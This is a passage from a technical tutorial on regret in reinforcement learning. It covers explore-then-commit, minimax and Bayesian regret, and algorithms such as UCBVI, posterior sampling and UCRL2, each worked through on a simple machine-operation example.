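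The lemma also holds for a fixed horizon if visits are counted without discounting. In a ten-step episode, a fast step loses 0.5 in each of the first eight steps, 1 in the ninth and nothing in the tenth. Always running fast leads to 5.55 expected visits to G in the first eight steps and 0.67 in the ninth. This gives 5.55 × 0.5 + 0.67 × 1 = 3.45, the same regret per episode as before.

### Exploring at a constant rate

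As the previous section showed, an operator who never stops picking random actions keeps losing reward, even with accurate estimates. In the ten-step task, an operator who picks a random action 10 per cent of the time loses 0.29 in reward per episode by the lemma, or about 29,000 over 100,000 episodes. The regret is therefore proportional to the number of episodes, K.

*A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) makes the same point about bandits. Lowering the exploration rate over time can make regret grow more slowly than the number of steps. This may matter less in practice, because a small constant rate adds little regret over a short enough run. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) uses only fixed rates in its experiments because an earlier empirical study had found no practical advantage in lowering them.

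### Exploring first and then committing

Another simple approach is to explore for a while, pick the action that looks best, and stick with it. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, give the example of a company that shows two website layouts to equal numbers of users and then keeps the more profitable one for the rest of the month. They study two actions whose rewards are normally distributed with variance 1. If the averages differ by Δ and the learner tries each action n times out of T rounds, the expected regret is

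nΔ + (T − 2n) × Δ × Pr(the worse action looks better after n tries).

The first term is the cost of the test, and the second is the cost of drawing the wrong conclusion from it. For Δ = 0.5 and T = 10,000, the formula gives:

| Tries of each action | Chance of choosing the worse action | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 663 |
| 71 | 0.14% | 43 |
| 147 | 0.0009% | 74 |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 500 |

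After n tries of each action, the chance of choosing the wrong one is at most e^(−nΔ²/4), which falls exponentially with n. About 4 log(T)/Δ² tries of each action reduce this chance to 1/T, and the total regret over T rounds is then roughly 4 log(T)/Δ. Because log(T) grows far more slowly than T, the average regret per round approaches zero as T grows.

The right n depends on Δ, which the learner usually doesn't know. If the gap is really 0.1, testing each action 71 times gives an expected regret of about 280, while the best n, about 656, gives 96. The learner can instead use the data to decide when to stop testing, but it still can't switch actions after committing to one, even if later results are poor. Garivier and colleagues prove that, for large T, even the best strategies of this kind have twice the regret of the best strategies that mix exploring and exploiting throughout.

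This factor of two is sometimes worth accepting. *Double Explore-then-Commit* (2020) points out that strategies with separate stages need the outcomes only when they switch from one stage to the next. This is convenient in clinical trials, for example, where results often arrive in batches.

### Worst-case and Bayesian regret

These figures are all for one known task, but a learner that doesn't know its task needs a guarantee covering every task it might face. *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to summarise regret across tasks in a single number. Worst-case regret is the learner's regret on the task where that regret is highest, and minimax regret is the lowest worst-case regret any learner can achieve. Bayesian regret is the average regret across tasks, weighted by each task's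 prior probability.

Suppose the operator has a single ten-step episode and doesn't know whether the machine is the usual one or a sturdy one that never breaks. The operator must choose in advance between the careful plan, which returns 11 on either machine, and running fast throughout, which returns 7.55 on the usual machine and 20 on the sturdy one.

| Plan | Regret on the usual machine | Regret on the sturdy machine |
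|---|---|---|
| careful, then one fast step | 0 | 9 |
| always fast | 3.45 | 0 |

If the operator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the machine is sturdy, the careful plan is better, with a Bayesian regret of 0.9 against 3.1 for running fast. Running fast has the smaller worst-case regret, 3.45 against 9. An operator who runs fast with probability 0.72 and otherwise follows the careful plan lowers the worst-case expected regret further, to 2.49 on either machine.

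That figure is also the Bayesian regret under the least favourable prior, which gives the sturdy machine a probability of 0.28. Under that prior, both plans have an expected regret of 2.49. Bongole and colleagues prove that minimax regret equals Bayesian regret under the least favourable prior whenever regret is bounded and there are finitely many states, actions and possible environments. An upper bound on Bayesian regret that holds for every prior is therefore also an upper bound on minimax regret.

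The choice between Bayesian and worst-case regret depends mostly on whether there is a prior worth trusting. Minimising Bayesian regret is the same as maximising expected reward under the prior, because the optimal return in each environment doesn't depend on the learner. Murphy notes that the solution automatically explores the right amount, but that computing it is intractable in general. A designer who minimises worst-case regret needs no prior, but has to design the exploration by hand.

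### Adversarial regret

In the adversarial setting, the rewards can change arbitrarily between episodes, and an opponent may even choose them. No single policy is then optimal in every episode, so regret is usually measured against the best fixed policy in hindsight, which is the one that would have earned the most total reward if the learner had used it in every episode.

This can be a weak standard. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 in odd rounds and 0 in even rounds, and a second action does the opposite. Each action averages 0.5 per round, so a learner that also averages 0.5 has no regret, even though starting with the first action and alternating would have averaged 1. A learner that alternates this way has negative regret, which is impossible under the episodic definition above.

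In another respect the standard is demanding, because the learner has to meet it for every possible sequence of rewards. If an opponent can predict which of two actions the learner will choose each round, it can give that action a reward of 0 and the other a reward of 1. After T rounds the learner has earned nothing, while one of the actions would have earned at least T/2. The learner therefore has to randomise. One method, exponential weights, chooses each action with a probability that grows exponentially with the total reward it would have earned so far. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) proves that the method's expected regret is at most √(T log(N)/2) for N actions with rewards between 0 and 1, if the learner sees the rewards of all actions after each round. For two actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 59.

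The performance difference lemma helps extend such results to MDPs. *Narrowing the Gap between Adversarial and Stochastic MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) uses the version that weights states by how often the better policy, here the fixed benchmark, visits them. These weights are the same in every episode because neither the benchmark nor the transitions change. A learner with low regret in each state separately therefore has low regret overall.

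Dynamic regret is a stricter standard that compares the learner with the best policy at each moment instead of the best fixed policy. Murphy explains that bounding dynamic regret requires an assumption about how often and how much the environment changes.

### The average and the tail

Even for a fixed task, regret varies from run to run, because the learner's choices depend on the data it happens to see. A low expected regret can hide a small chance of a very large loss. In the table of tests above, 71 tries of each action gave the lowest expected regret, 43. The regret of a single run is 35.5 if the learner commits to the better action and about 4,960 if it commits to the worse one, which happens in roughly one run in 700. With 147 tries of each, the expected regret rises to 74, but the learner commits to the worse action in only about one run in 110,000.

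Khodadadian and Moharrami (2025), in *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning*, find a similar trade-off in MDPs. In their algorithms, larger exploration bonuses raise the bound on expected regret but make the bound on the probability of extreme regret fall faster. They also cite a result by Fan and Glynn that bandit algorithms tuned for the lowest possible expected regret can have regret distributions with extremely heavy tails. Such algorithms explore barely enough, so an unlucky early sample can keep them choosing a worse arm for a long time. In medicine or robotics, it seems reasonable to accept a somewhat higher expected regret to avoid this.

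### Regret, PAC guarantees and the final policy

Sometimes, as when an agent trains in a simulator, the designer may care only about how good the final policy is, not about the losses during learning. The usual guarantee is then PAC ("probably approximately correct"), which means that with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner returns a policy whose value is within ε of optimal.

A regret bound can provide such a policy. The last policy the learner plays may be a bad one, since it could be exploring in the final episode. But if we pick one of the K policies uniformly at random, its expected loss is exactly the expected regret divided by K, assuming that every episode starts from the same state. Chen and colleagues then apply Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss of the chosen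 policy is therefore at most

E[Regret(K)] / (Kδ).

If the expected regret is 10√K and K is one million, the average loss is 0.01. The chosen policy is therefore within 0.1 of optimal with probability at least 90 per cent. Chen and colleagues extend the argument to random starting states by adding a dummy first step that leads to them.

To use this method, the learner has to know in advance how many episodes are enough. *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the method can't be applied directly to regret bounds that depend on properties of the particular task, such as the unknown gaps between actions.

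Turning a PAC guarantee into a regret bound is harder. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) uses a version of PAC for learners that keep running, which limits the number of episodes in which the learner falls more than ε short of the optimal policy. A learner can meet this condition and still fall short by ε/2 in every episode, so its regret grows in proportion to time. Many PAC algorithms behave this way because they stop learning once they have found a good enough policy.

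Dann and colleagues also prove that, for small enough ε, no algorithm can satisfy a PAC guarantee of this kind and also keep expected regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds on every two-action bandit. A PAC guarantee limits how often the learner tries an action that looks worse by more than ε. But if the learner gives up on an action after finitely many tries, that action may have been the better one and given low rewards by chance. The learner then loses a fixed amount in every later round. To keep expected regret low on every bandit, it has to keep trying each action forever, though more and more rarely, and each of these tries may be a mistake larger than ε.

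A few severe mistakes can also produce the same regret as many small ones. A treatment policy that falls 0.1 short of the optimal reward for each of 1,000 patients has the same regret as one that falls 10 short for each of ten patients. Dann and colleagues point out that an algorithm with an optimal regret bound could still give infinitely many patients the worst possible treatment, as long as it does so rarely enough. They propose a stronger guarantee, Uniform-PAC, which with high probability limits the number of mistakes of every size at once. With high probability, a learner that satisfies it converges to optimal behaviour and has low regret. For high-stakes uses, this seems closer to what people want than a bound on regret alone.

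### What regret leaves out

Regret is relative to a set of policies, and low regret is easy to achieve against a narrow set. In the ten-step task, the best policy that ignores how many steps remain is to run carefully throughout. An operator who does this has zero regret against the set of such policies, but earns 1 less reward per episode than the plan that ends on a fast step. Tasks that never restart need a different definition, because the learner's earlier choices affect which state it is in.

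Regret also depends on the stated reward. Suppose a repair really costs 2, but the designer enters it as 1. At γ = 0.9, as in the first section, this makes it optimal to run the machine fast. An operator who always does so has zero regret under the stated reward, but loses 2.41 in every run when repairs are counted at their real cost.

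## How small regret can be made in episodic tasks

A learner that starts without knowing its task has to lose some reward while it finds out. For episodic MDPs with rewards between 0 and 1, minimax regret grows in proportion to

√(H³SAK)

once the number of episodes K is large. Here H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states at each step and A the number of actions, and the transition probabilities may differ from step to step.

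For a task with 10 steps, 20 states and 4 actions, the rate, ignoring constants, gives an average shortfall of 2.8 per episode after 10,000 episodes and 0.28 after a million, out of a possible return of 10.

*Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) gives a full proof that no algorithm can beat this rate. The 2017 algorithm UCBVI came within logarithmic factors of it, but no algorithm matched it up to a constant until October 2026.

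### One better choice among many

The lower bound comes from a task in which one choice is slightly better than the others, and the agent doesn't know which. The agent begins in a waiting state and decides at which step to leave. It then moves down a tree of states to a leaf and takes an action there, which sends it to a good state or a bad state for the rest of the episode. The good state gives a reward of 1 per step and the bad state gives 0, but rewards begin only after the latest possible arrival, so waiting doesn't reduce the total reward the agent can collect.

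One combination of leaving time, leaf and action leads to the good state with probability ½ + ε, and every other combination does so with probability ½. The agent can find the better combination only by trying them, so the task is effectively a bandit with N arms, one for each combination. N is proportional to HSA because the number of leaving times grows with H and the number of leaves with S.

Suppose there are 800 combinations and 10,000 episodes, and ε is 0.1. The learner can try each combination 12.5 times on average. Even after 100 tries, the observed success rate has a standard error of 0.05, so a probability of 0.6 is only two standard errors away from 0.5. The learner would need at least 80,000 episodes to try every combination 100 times.

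To find the better combination, the learner generally needs about 1/ε² tries of each combination, or N/ε² episodes in all. If ε is around √(N/K), it runs out of episodes first. The proof compares each version of the task with one that has no better combination. In that version, the learner's K tries are spread over N combinations, so most combinations get few tries. Making one of these slightly better barely changes what the learner sees, and therefore what it does. For ε = √(N/K)/(2√2), which is 0.1 in the example, the learner misses the better combination in at least about half of the episodes, averaged over all the choices of which combination is better.

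Each miss loses ε times the reward available in the good state, and that reward is proportional to H. The total loss is therefore of order K × √(N/K) × H = H√(NK), which becomes √(H³SAK) when N is proportional to HSA. The constant in the proof is about 1/118, so the figures of 2.8 and 0.28 show only how the shortfall scales and are not lower bounds on its size.

If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, the learner doesn't have to discover the right moment to leave. The number of arms is therefore smaller by a factor of H, and the lower bound becomes √(H²SAK).

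Published rates often look different from these because papers define S and T differently. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) gives √(HSAT), where T = KH is the number of steps and the transitions are the same at every step. Substituting for T gives √(H²SAK). The algorithm also works when transitions change between steps if each state-step pair counts as a separate state, which multiplies S by H and gives √(H³SAK). *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Adversarial MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (Li and Tsuchiya, 2026) gives H√(SAT), where T is the number of episodes and S is the total number of states across all steps. If S instead counts the states at each step, this is also √(H³SAK).

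### UCBVI: planning with bonuses

A learner that plans as if its estimates were correct can give up on a good action after early bad luck, as with the two headlines. UCBVI, short for upper confidence bound value iteration, relies on optimism instead. It scores uncertain actions as if they were as good as the data allow, so that the agent tries them. Azar and colleagues designed it for known rewards and unknown transitions. It repeats four steps in every episode:

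1. Count how often each action in each state has led to each next state, and use the shares as estimates of the transition probabilities.
2. Give every state and action a bonus that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state.
3. Plan backwards from the last step. The score of an action is its reward, plus the estimated average value of the next state, plus the bonus. Scores are capped at H, the largest possible return, and an untried action scores exactly H.
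4. Take the action with the highest score at each step of the episode, then add the new transitions to the counts.

The planning takes about as much computation as solving a known MDP of the same size.

In the middle of a ten-step episode, being in G is worth 3 more than being in B. If fast running breaks the machine with probability p, a fast step is therefore worth 1 − 3p more than a careful one, so running fast is better when p is below 1/3. Suppose the operator knows these values but not p, and has run the machine carefully so often that careful running no longer gets a bonus. If fast running gets a bonus of 5/√n after n fast steps, the operator keeps running fast while 5/√n exceeds 3p̂ − 1, where p̂ is the share of fast steps that broke the machine. For the usual machine, p̂ is close to 0.5, so the operator takes about 100 fast steps before switching to careful running. Each fast step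 loses 0.5, for a total loss of about 50 in reward.

Now suppose the machine breaks on only 10 per cent of fast steps, but happens to break on the first. An operator without bonuses would estimate p̂ = 1 and never run it fast again. The optimistic operator would try again, because the bonus of 5 outweighs the estimated loss of 2.

The published algorithm uses a much larger bonus. In its simpler version, the bonus is 7HL/√n, where L = ln(5SAT/δ) and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. For the machine over 10,000 ten-step episodes, with δ = 0.05, this bonus exceeds the largest possible return until the operator has tried an action about 15,000 times. The proof works with constants this large, but the bonus would be a poor rule for operating the machine.

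### Why bonuses limit regret

Azar and colleagues first show that, with high probability, UCBVI never underestimates an optimal value. The proof works backwards from the end of the episode, where the estimated and true values are both zero. If no estimate for step h + 1 is below the true optimal value, an estimate for step h can be too low only if the learner's estimate of the next state's average optimal value is too low by more than the bonus. The learner estimates this average from n samples of a number between 0 and H, so the error is rarely larger than about H/√n times a logarithmic factor, and the bonus is large enough to cover it.

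Since the optimal value is at most the estimated value, the regret of an episode is at most the difference between the estimated value of the learner's policy and its true value. Each state and action visited in the episode adds to this difference the bonus and the error in the estimated transitions, which the bonus also bounds. The regret of an episode is therefore at most the sum of the bonuses along its path, up to a constant factor and some random noise. When the estimates are too optimistic, the learner either still earns the high return they predicted or collects data that lower them.

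The last step is to add up the bonuses. Over N visits to one state and action, the terms 1/√n add up to less than 2√N. The sum is 18.6 for 100 visits and 198.5 for 10,000, so a hundred times as many visits make it about ten times larger. The sum over all states and actions is largest when the KH steps are spread evenly over the SA pairs, and it is then at most 2√(SAKH). Multiplying by H gives a regret of order √(H³SAK), up to logarithms.

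The transitions here are the same at every step, so the lower bound is √(H²SAK). The regret bound for the simpler version of UCBVI is therefore too high by a factor of √H, even though it has the same form as the lower bound at the start of the section. It still improved on earlier methods such as UCRL2, which put confidence limits around the whole list of transition probabilities out of each state and action. Doing so adds a factor of √S, which UCBVI avoids because it only has to bound the error in one number, the average value of the next state.

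### What the variance-based bonus saves

A bonus of H/√n allows for the next state to be worth anything from 0 to H. Usually the next state is far more predictable. For example, careful running always leaves the machine in G. The second version of UCBVI replaces H with the standard deviation of the estimated value of the next state, and adds smaller terms to cover errors in that estimate.

By the law of total variance, if the rewards are not random, the variances of the next state's value over an episode add up, on average, to the variance of the total return. The return lies between 0 and H, so its variance can't exceed H². The simpler bonus in effect allows a variance of H² at each of the H steps, or H³ in total. The regret bound depends on the square root of this total, so the variance-based bonus lowers the bound by a factor of √H.

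If an operator always runs the machine fast, the variances over ten steps add up to 12.3, which is also the variance of the ten-step return. Adding 2 to each reward and dividing by 4 puts the rewards between 0 and 1 and lowers this variance to 0.77, whereas the simpler bonus allows for a total variance of 1,000.

With this change, UCBVI's regret is of order √(H²SAK), which matches the lower bound for unchanging transitions up to logarithmic factors. But the bound also includes a very large additive term, 2500H²S²AL². In the task with 10 steps, 20 states and 4 actions, with δ = 0.05, the whole bound falls below HK, the most any learner could lose, only after about 60 billion episodes. The algorithm may well do better than its guarantee, but for a task of this size the guarantee is only of theoretical interest.

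### Removing the last logarithm

UCBVI's bonuses have to be large enough to keep every estimate optimistic in every episode, with probability 1 − δ. If this fails, the learner could lose up to HK, so δ has to be about 1/K to keep the expected regret low. The bonus then contains a factor of about √(log K), even for actions that the learner has tried thousands of times. In *Closing the Log Gap*, Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026) compared earlier near-optimal algorithms and found an extra factor of at least √(log K) in each algorithm's expected regret bound. After a million episodes, this factor is 3.7. They argue that better proofs could not remove it, because work on bandits has shown that a fixed logarithm in the bonus increases regret.

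Their algorithm, MORE-UCBVI, counts, plans and acts as UCBVI does, but for well-tried actions its bonus is roughly

√( (σ²/n) × log(B/(nσ²)) ), with B = HK/(SA),

where σ² is the estimated variance of the next state's value and the logarithm is never allowed to fall below 1. The idea comes from a bandit algorithm called MOSS. In the example task with a million episodes, B is 125,000. For σ² = 1, the logarithm is 7.1 after 100 tries, 2.5 after 10,000 and 1 from about 46,000 tries onwards. A fixed log K would be 13.8 throughout. Over 12,500 tries, the average for each state and action at a given step, the bonuses add up to about 450 instead of 830, if we leave out the same constants in both cases.

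With bonuses this small, some estimates fall below the true optimal values, and UCBVI's proof no longer works. Zamir and colleagues instead bound the effect of the underestimates. An average underestimate at one step adds at most 1 + 1/(4H) times its size to the underestimate at the step before. Over H steps, these factors multiply to less than 2, which keeps small underestimates from growing large.

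Increasing B raises the bonuses, which add about HSA√B to the regret, but reduces the underestimates, which add about H²K/√B. At B = HK/(SA) both terms equal √(H³SAK), so the expected regret matches the lower bound with no logarithm in the leading term. Zamir and colleagues worked out most of the proof themselves, but credit ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and ChatGPT 6 Astra with helping to remove two smaller logarithmic factors, one in H and one in S.

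The result holds only for large K, because the bound has a second term, H³S²A(log K)². Ignoring constants, the leading term exceeds this term after about 30 trillion episodes in the example task. The new bound settles a question about the best possible rate, but it gives no useful guarantee for tasks of realistic length. Zamir and colleagues list reducing the second term as future work, along with studying tasks whose transitions stay the same.

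A designer who only wants a good final policy can also use the same algorithm. As the previous section showed, a random pick from the policies played is near-optimal with a probability that depends on the average regret. The designer can raise that probability to 1 − δ by repeating the run about log(1/δ) times, testing the picks and keeping the best. Finding a policy within ε of optimal this way takes on the order of H³SA log(1/δ)/ε² episodes, provided ε is small enough and δ is not extremely small. This matches a lower bound that Darwiche Domingues and colleagues proved with the same hidden-choice task.

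### Posterior sampling

Posterior sampling is an alternative to optimism for making a learner explore. The learner starts with a prior over possible MDPs and updates it with each observation. Before every episode, it draws one MDP at random from the current posterior and follows the best policy for that MDP.

Suppose the operator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the machine is the sturdy one that never breaks. In the first episode, the operator runs the machine fast throughout with probability 0.1, and otherwise follows the careful plan. A single breakdown rules out the sturdy machine. If the machine survives nine fast steps, the probability that it is sturdy rises to 98 per cent, and the operator will run it fast in nearly every later episode. The operator explores only while in doubt, and does so without any bonus.

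The analysis uses a symmetry instead of optimism. Given the data so far, the true MDP and the sampled one have the same probability distribution, so their optimal values are equal on average. The expected regret of an episode is therefore the expected difference between the chosen policy's value in the sampled MDP and its value in the true one. This difference shrinks as the data narrow down the transition probabilities.

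Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, proved that posterior sampling has a Bayesian regret of order √(H³SAK), up to logarithmic factors, for every prior. Earlier results either had a worse rate or needed special priors, such as those where learning about one state gives no information about any other. Goo and Hong assume that the learner can sample exactly from its posterior, which may be hard for a complicated prior.

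*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that a Bayesian guarantee allows the algorithm to learn slowly on particular MDPs, and that modified versions that combine sampling with optimism have worst-case guarantees. Goo and Hong's bound holds for every prior, so the result by Bongole and colleagues turns it into a bound on minimax regret, at least when there are finitely many possible environments. But the minimax bound doesn't apply to a learner with one particular prior. If an operator's prior rules out the sturdy machine, the operator will never draw it, and will lose 9 per episode forever if the machine is in fact sturdy.

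### Q-learning with bonuses

UCBVI stores an estimate of every transition probability, which means 16,000 estimates in the example task if the transitions differ from step to step. Q-learning stores only 800 Q-values, and adding bonuses to its updates makes it optimistic in the same way. *Q-learning with Posterior Sampling* (2025) credits Jin and colleagues with the first near-optimal regret bound for this approach, in 2018. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their bound was of order √(H⁴SAK) in the notation used here, and Zhang and colleagues later lowered it to √(H³SAK).

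A recent version, UCB-Bernstein+, shows how such an algorithm works. Zhang, Xue and Zheng (2026), in *Variance-Aware Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Bounds for Online Reinforcement Learning*, start every Q-value at H and group the visits to each state, action and step into stages. Each stage is longer than the one before by a factor of about 1 + 1/H. At the end of a stage, the algorithm computes

reward + average estimated value of the next states seen in this stage + bonus,

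and lowers the Q-value to this number if it is smaller. The bonus depends on the variance of those next-state values. With H = 10, a late stage contains roughly the most recent tenth of all visits. The algorithm ignores older visits, whose next-state values it recorded when its estimates were less accurate.

With stages, the policy also changes rarely. The number of changes grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, which matters if each new policy is expensive to deploy. *Regret-Optimal Q-Learning with Low Cost for Single-Agent and Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines rare changes with the optimal regret rate and shortens the initial period before that rate applies. Zhang and colleagues treat the logarithm in the bonus as a number to tune, so the algorithm used in practice differs slightly from the one in the theorem.

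### When the bad actions are clearly worse

On most tasks, regret grows more slowly than the worst-case rate. In the UCBVI example, the operator stopped running the machine fast once the bonus 5/√n fell below the one-step loss of 0.5. More generally, with a bonus of c/√n and a one-step loss of Δ, the learner tries a bad action about c²/Δ² times and loses about c²/Δ in total. In UCBVI-style algorithms c² grows with log K, so regret grows as (log K)/Δ instead of √K.

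The two rates are consistent because the lower bound uses a different task for each K. That task has a gap of about √(N/K), so it gets harder as K grows. In any single task the gaps are fixed, so a logarithmic bound is smaller once K is large enough.

Simchowitz and Jamieson (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Gap-Dependent Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs*, proved the first logarithmic bounds for optimistic algorithms in episodic MDPs that hold from the first episode. Some earlier logarithmic bounds might apply only after a number of steps exponential in the size of the task. In their bound, each suboptimal action adds a term proportional to (log K)/Δ, where Δ, the action's gap, is the loss from taking it once. Optimal actions also add terms, which are divided by the smallest positive gap in the task. Taking an optimal action loses nothing, but overestimating its value also inflates the estimated values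 of earlier states, and in the analysis this error stops counting only when it is small compared with the smallest gap. They show that the optimistic algorithms known at the time could not avoid a term of this kind.

In *Sharp Gap-Dependent Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) sharpen the main terms for a different optimistic algorithm. They multiply each 1/Δ by the largest total variance a policy can encounter in an episode, given that it passes through a particular state, or by roughly H² if that is smaller. They also prove a lower bound that matches the terms for suboptimal actions, up to logarithms.

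For the ten-step machine, with rewards rescaled to between 0 and 1, the variance factor is about 1, far below the H² of 100. The one-step losses are 0.125 for running fast in each of the first eight steps, 0.25 for running fast in the ninth, and 0.25 for running carefully in the tenth. The inverses of these ten losses add up to 72. After a million episodes, 72 log K is about 1,000, whereas √(H³SAK) is about 63,000.

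But the upper bound also has an additive term of SAH⁴ max(S, H) log K. For the machine, this is 400,000 log K, or about 5.5 million after a million episodes. Ignoring constants, the logarithmic guarantee falls below the √K rate only after about 20 billion episodes. So although the main terms describe well what makes a task easy or hard to learn, the full bound is a poor estimate of a learner's actual regret.

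Zhang and colleagues studied Q-learning with variance-based bonuses and proved the first regret bounds for it that use a separate gap for each action. If the transitions are deterministic and all gaps equal Δ, their bound grows only with the cube root of 1/Δ.

### Rewards that change between episodes

All of these algorithms rely on averaging past experience, which works only if the task stays the same. In the adversarial setting, the transitions stay fixed but the rewards can change from episode to episode. If the learner sees only the rewards on its own path, it has to estimate the rewards for the states and actions it didn't visit.

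The lower bound is still √(H³SAK), but for years no algorithm was known to match it. In the example task, the two best earlier upper bounds were about 14 and 32 times the lower bound, ignoring logarithms. In November 2026, Li and Tsuchiya gave an algorithm whose regret bound matches the lower bound up to logarithms. So when the transitions are unknown, arbitrary changes in the rewards make the worst case no harder, to leading order.

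The algorithm works with losses, which are like rewards with the sign reversed. Before each episode, it chooses an occupancy measure for which the total estimated loss so far plus a penalty is low. The penalty keeps the choice from changing too abruptly. Two unknowns make this choice difficult.

The learner plans with estimated transitions, so a policy's true occupancy measure, which is how often it visits each state and action, differs from the planned one. Earlier methods bounded the effect of this difference using the largest error consistent with the data, which introduced an extra factor of √S into the regret bound. Li and Tsuchiya estimate the effect directly by comparing the value the algorithm predicted after an action with the value of the state that actually followed. They then add this estimate to the losses the algorithm minimises.

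The other difficulty is that the learner sees some losses less often than others. If it visits a state and action in a tenth of its episodes, each loss it observes there should count ten times. But the visit probability q depends on the unknown transitions, so the learner can't divide the loss by q. Instead, the algorithm passes on a small fraction c of the observed loss in every later episode, and each time lowers the remaining weight in proportion to a fresh estimate of q. On average, the fractions are c, c(1 − cq), c(1 − cq)² and so on, which add up to 1/q, so the loss gets the right weight without the algorithm ever calculating 1/q.

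The additive term is again very large. It is about 10¹³ in the example task, ignoring constants and logarithms, so the bound falls below HK only after about a trillion episodes.

If the learner knows the transitions, the best possible rate against changing rewards falls to √(H²SAK). *Data- and Variance-dependent Regret Bounds for Online Tabular MDPs* (Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi, 2026) gives algorithms for this case that don't require specifying whether the rewards are adversarial. Their regret grows as √K, up to logarithmic factors, if the rewards change arbitrarily, and only as a power of log K if the rewards are drawn at random from a fixed distribution and the bad actions are clearly worse. If an adversary corrupts some of the random rewards, the regret rises with the square root of the total corruption. The paper leaves extending these guarantees to unknown transitions as an open problem.

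## Learning without resets: recovery time and irreversible actions

The bounds in the previous section rely on a fresh start every H steps, so the agent can lose at most H in reward before it restarts. Without restarts, the agent has to continue from whatever state its last action led to. As Ortner (2019) notes in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning via Markov Chain Concentration*, regret bounds for this setting carry over easily to episodic tasks, but the reverse is not true.

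### Gain, bias and diameter

For an agent that never restarts, the usual benchmark is the gain, which is a policy's long-run average reward per step. If ρ* is the highest gain of any policy, the regret after T steps is

Regret(T) = Tρ* − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T).

For the machine, ρ* is 1 and running it fast has a gain of 2/3, so an operator who always runs it fast has a regret of about T/3.

The bias h(s) of a policy compares starting states by the total reward expected from each, after subtracting the gain at every step. Under careful running it is 0 in G and −3 in B, as before. The span of the bias is its highest value minus its lowest, here 3. This is the most reward an agent can lose by being in the wrong state, provided it acts optimally from then on.

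The optimal bias h* does the job that V* did in discounted tasks. The one-step loss of an action is

h*(s) + ρ* − [R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) h*(s′)].

For a fast step in G, this is 0 + 1 − [2 + ½ × 0 + ½ × (−3)] = 0.5. When we add up these losses over a run, most of the bias terms cancel, as in the performance difference lemma. The expected regret is the expected sum of the one-step losses, plus the expected bias of the last state minus that of the first. An operator who always runs fast spends two-thirds of the steps in G and loses 0.5 on each, which again gives a regret of 1/3 per step. The difference between the two remaining bias terms is never larger than the span, so it matters only in short runs, such as one that stops after a breakdown but before the repair.

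The diameter D is the largest average number of steps needed to get from one state to another, using the policy that is fastest on average for each pair of states. The machine goes from B to G in one step. Getting from G to B takes two fast steps on average, because each breaks the machine with probability 0.5, so D is 2.

If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the span is at most D. The agent could travel from the worse of two states to the better one in at most D steps on average, miss at most D in reward on the way, and then continue as if it had started there. To apply this section's bounds to the machine, we rescale its rewards to between 0 and 1, as before. Careful running then earns 0.75 per step, the span is 0.75, and the diameter is still 2.

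### UCRL2

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) introduced the diameter in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, together with an algorithm called UCRL2. It is optimistic, like UCBVI, but instead of adding bonuses it considers every MDP that is compatible with the data. It repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the rewards and transition probabilities from the data so far.
2. Form the set of plausible MDPs, whose rewards and transition probabilities differ from the estimates by no more than a margin. The margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state.
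3. Find the plausible MDP, and the policy for it, that together give the highest gain.
4. Follow that policy until the number of times the agent has tried some action in some state has doubled, then return to step 1.

The third step can't check every plausible MDP, because there are infinitely many. Jaksch and colleagues instead use a version of value iteration in which choosing an action includes choosing its transition probabilities from the plausible range. In each sweep, the algorithm moves as much probability as the margin allows from the next states with the lowest values to the one with the highest.

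As in the UCBVI example, suppose the operator doesn't know the probability that a fast step breaks the machine, and running fast is better only if that probability is below 1/3. If the guarantee is allowed to fail with probability δ = 0.05, the operator needs about 3,200 fast steps before the plausible range around the observed breakage rate of 0.5 excludes 1/3. Each of these steps loses 0.5 in the original units, so the total loss is about 1,600. The operator may keep running fast for longer, because UCRL2 replans only when a count doubles.

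The doubling rule keeps the number of plans small, at most about 1,330 in a million steps with 20 states and 4 actions. Infrequent replanning also helps to limit regret, because an agent that changes its plan halfway to a distant, rewarding state has wasted the steps it took. The proof allows for a loss of up to D at each change.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of UCRL2 is at most

34 × DS√(AT log(T/δ)).

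The regret bound depends on the diameter D because the values of any two states in the optimistic plan differ by at most D, so an error in the transition probabilities is multiplied by at most about D. The margins add up to roughly S√(AT), by the same sum of 1/√n terms as for UCBVI. Jaksch and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can keep its regret below 0.015√(DSAT) on every MDP, if S and A are at least 10 and D and T are large enough. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the two bounds differ by a factor of √(DS).

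As with UCBVI, the constants are too large for the guarantee to be very useful in practice. For about the first 115 million steps with δ = 0.05, the upper bound exceeds the regret of an operator who always runs the machine fast.

### From diameter to span

The diameter can greatly exaggerate how hard a task is. Suppose a fast step breaks the machine with probability 1 in 1,000. Getting from G to B now takes 1,000 steps on average, so the diameter is 1,000. But nobody wants to get to B, and a breakdown still takes only one step to repair. After rescaling, the span is about 1.

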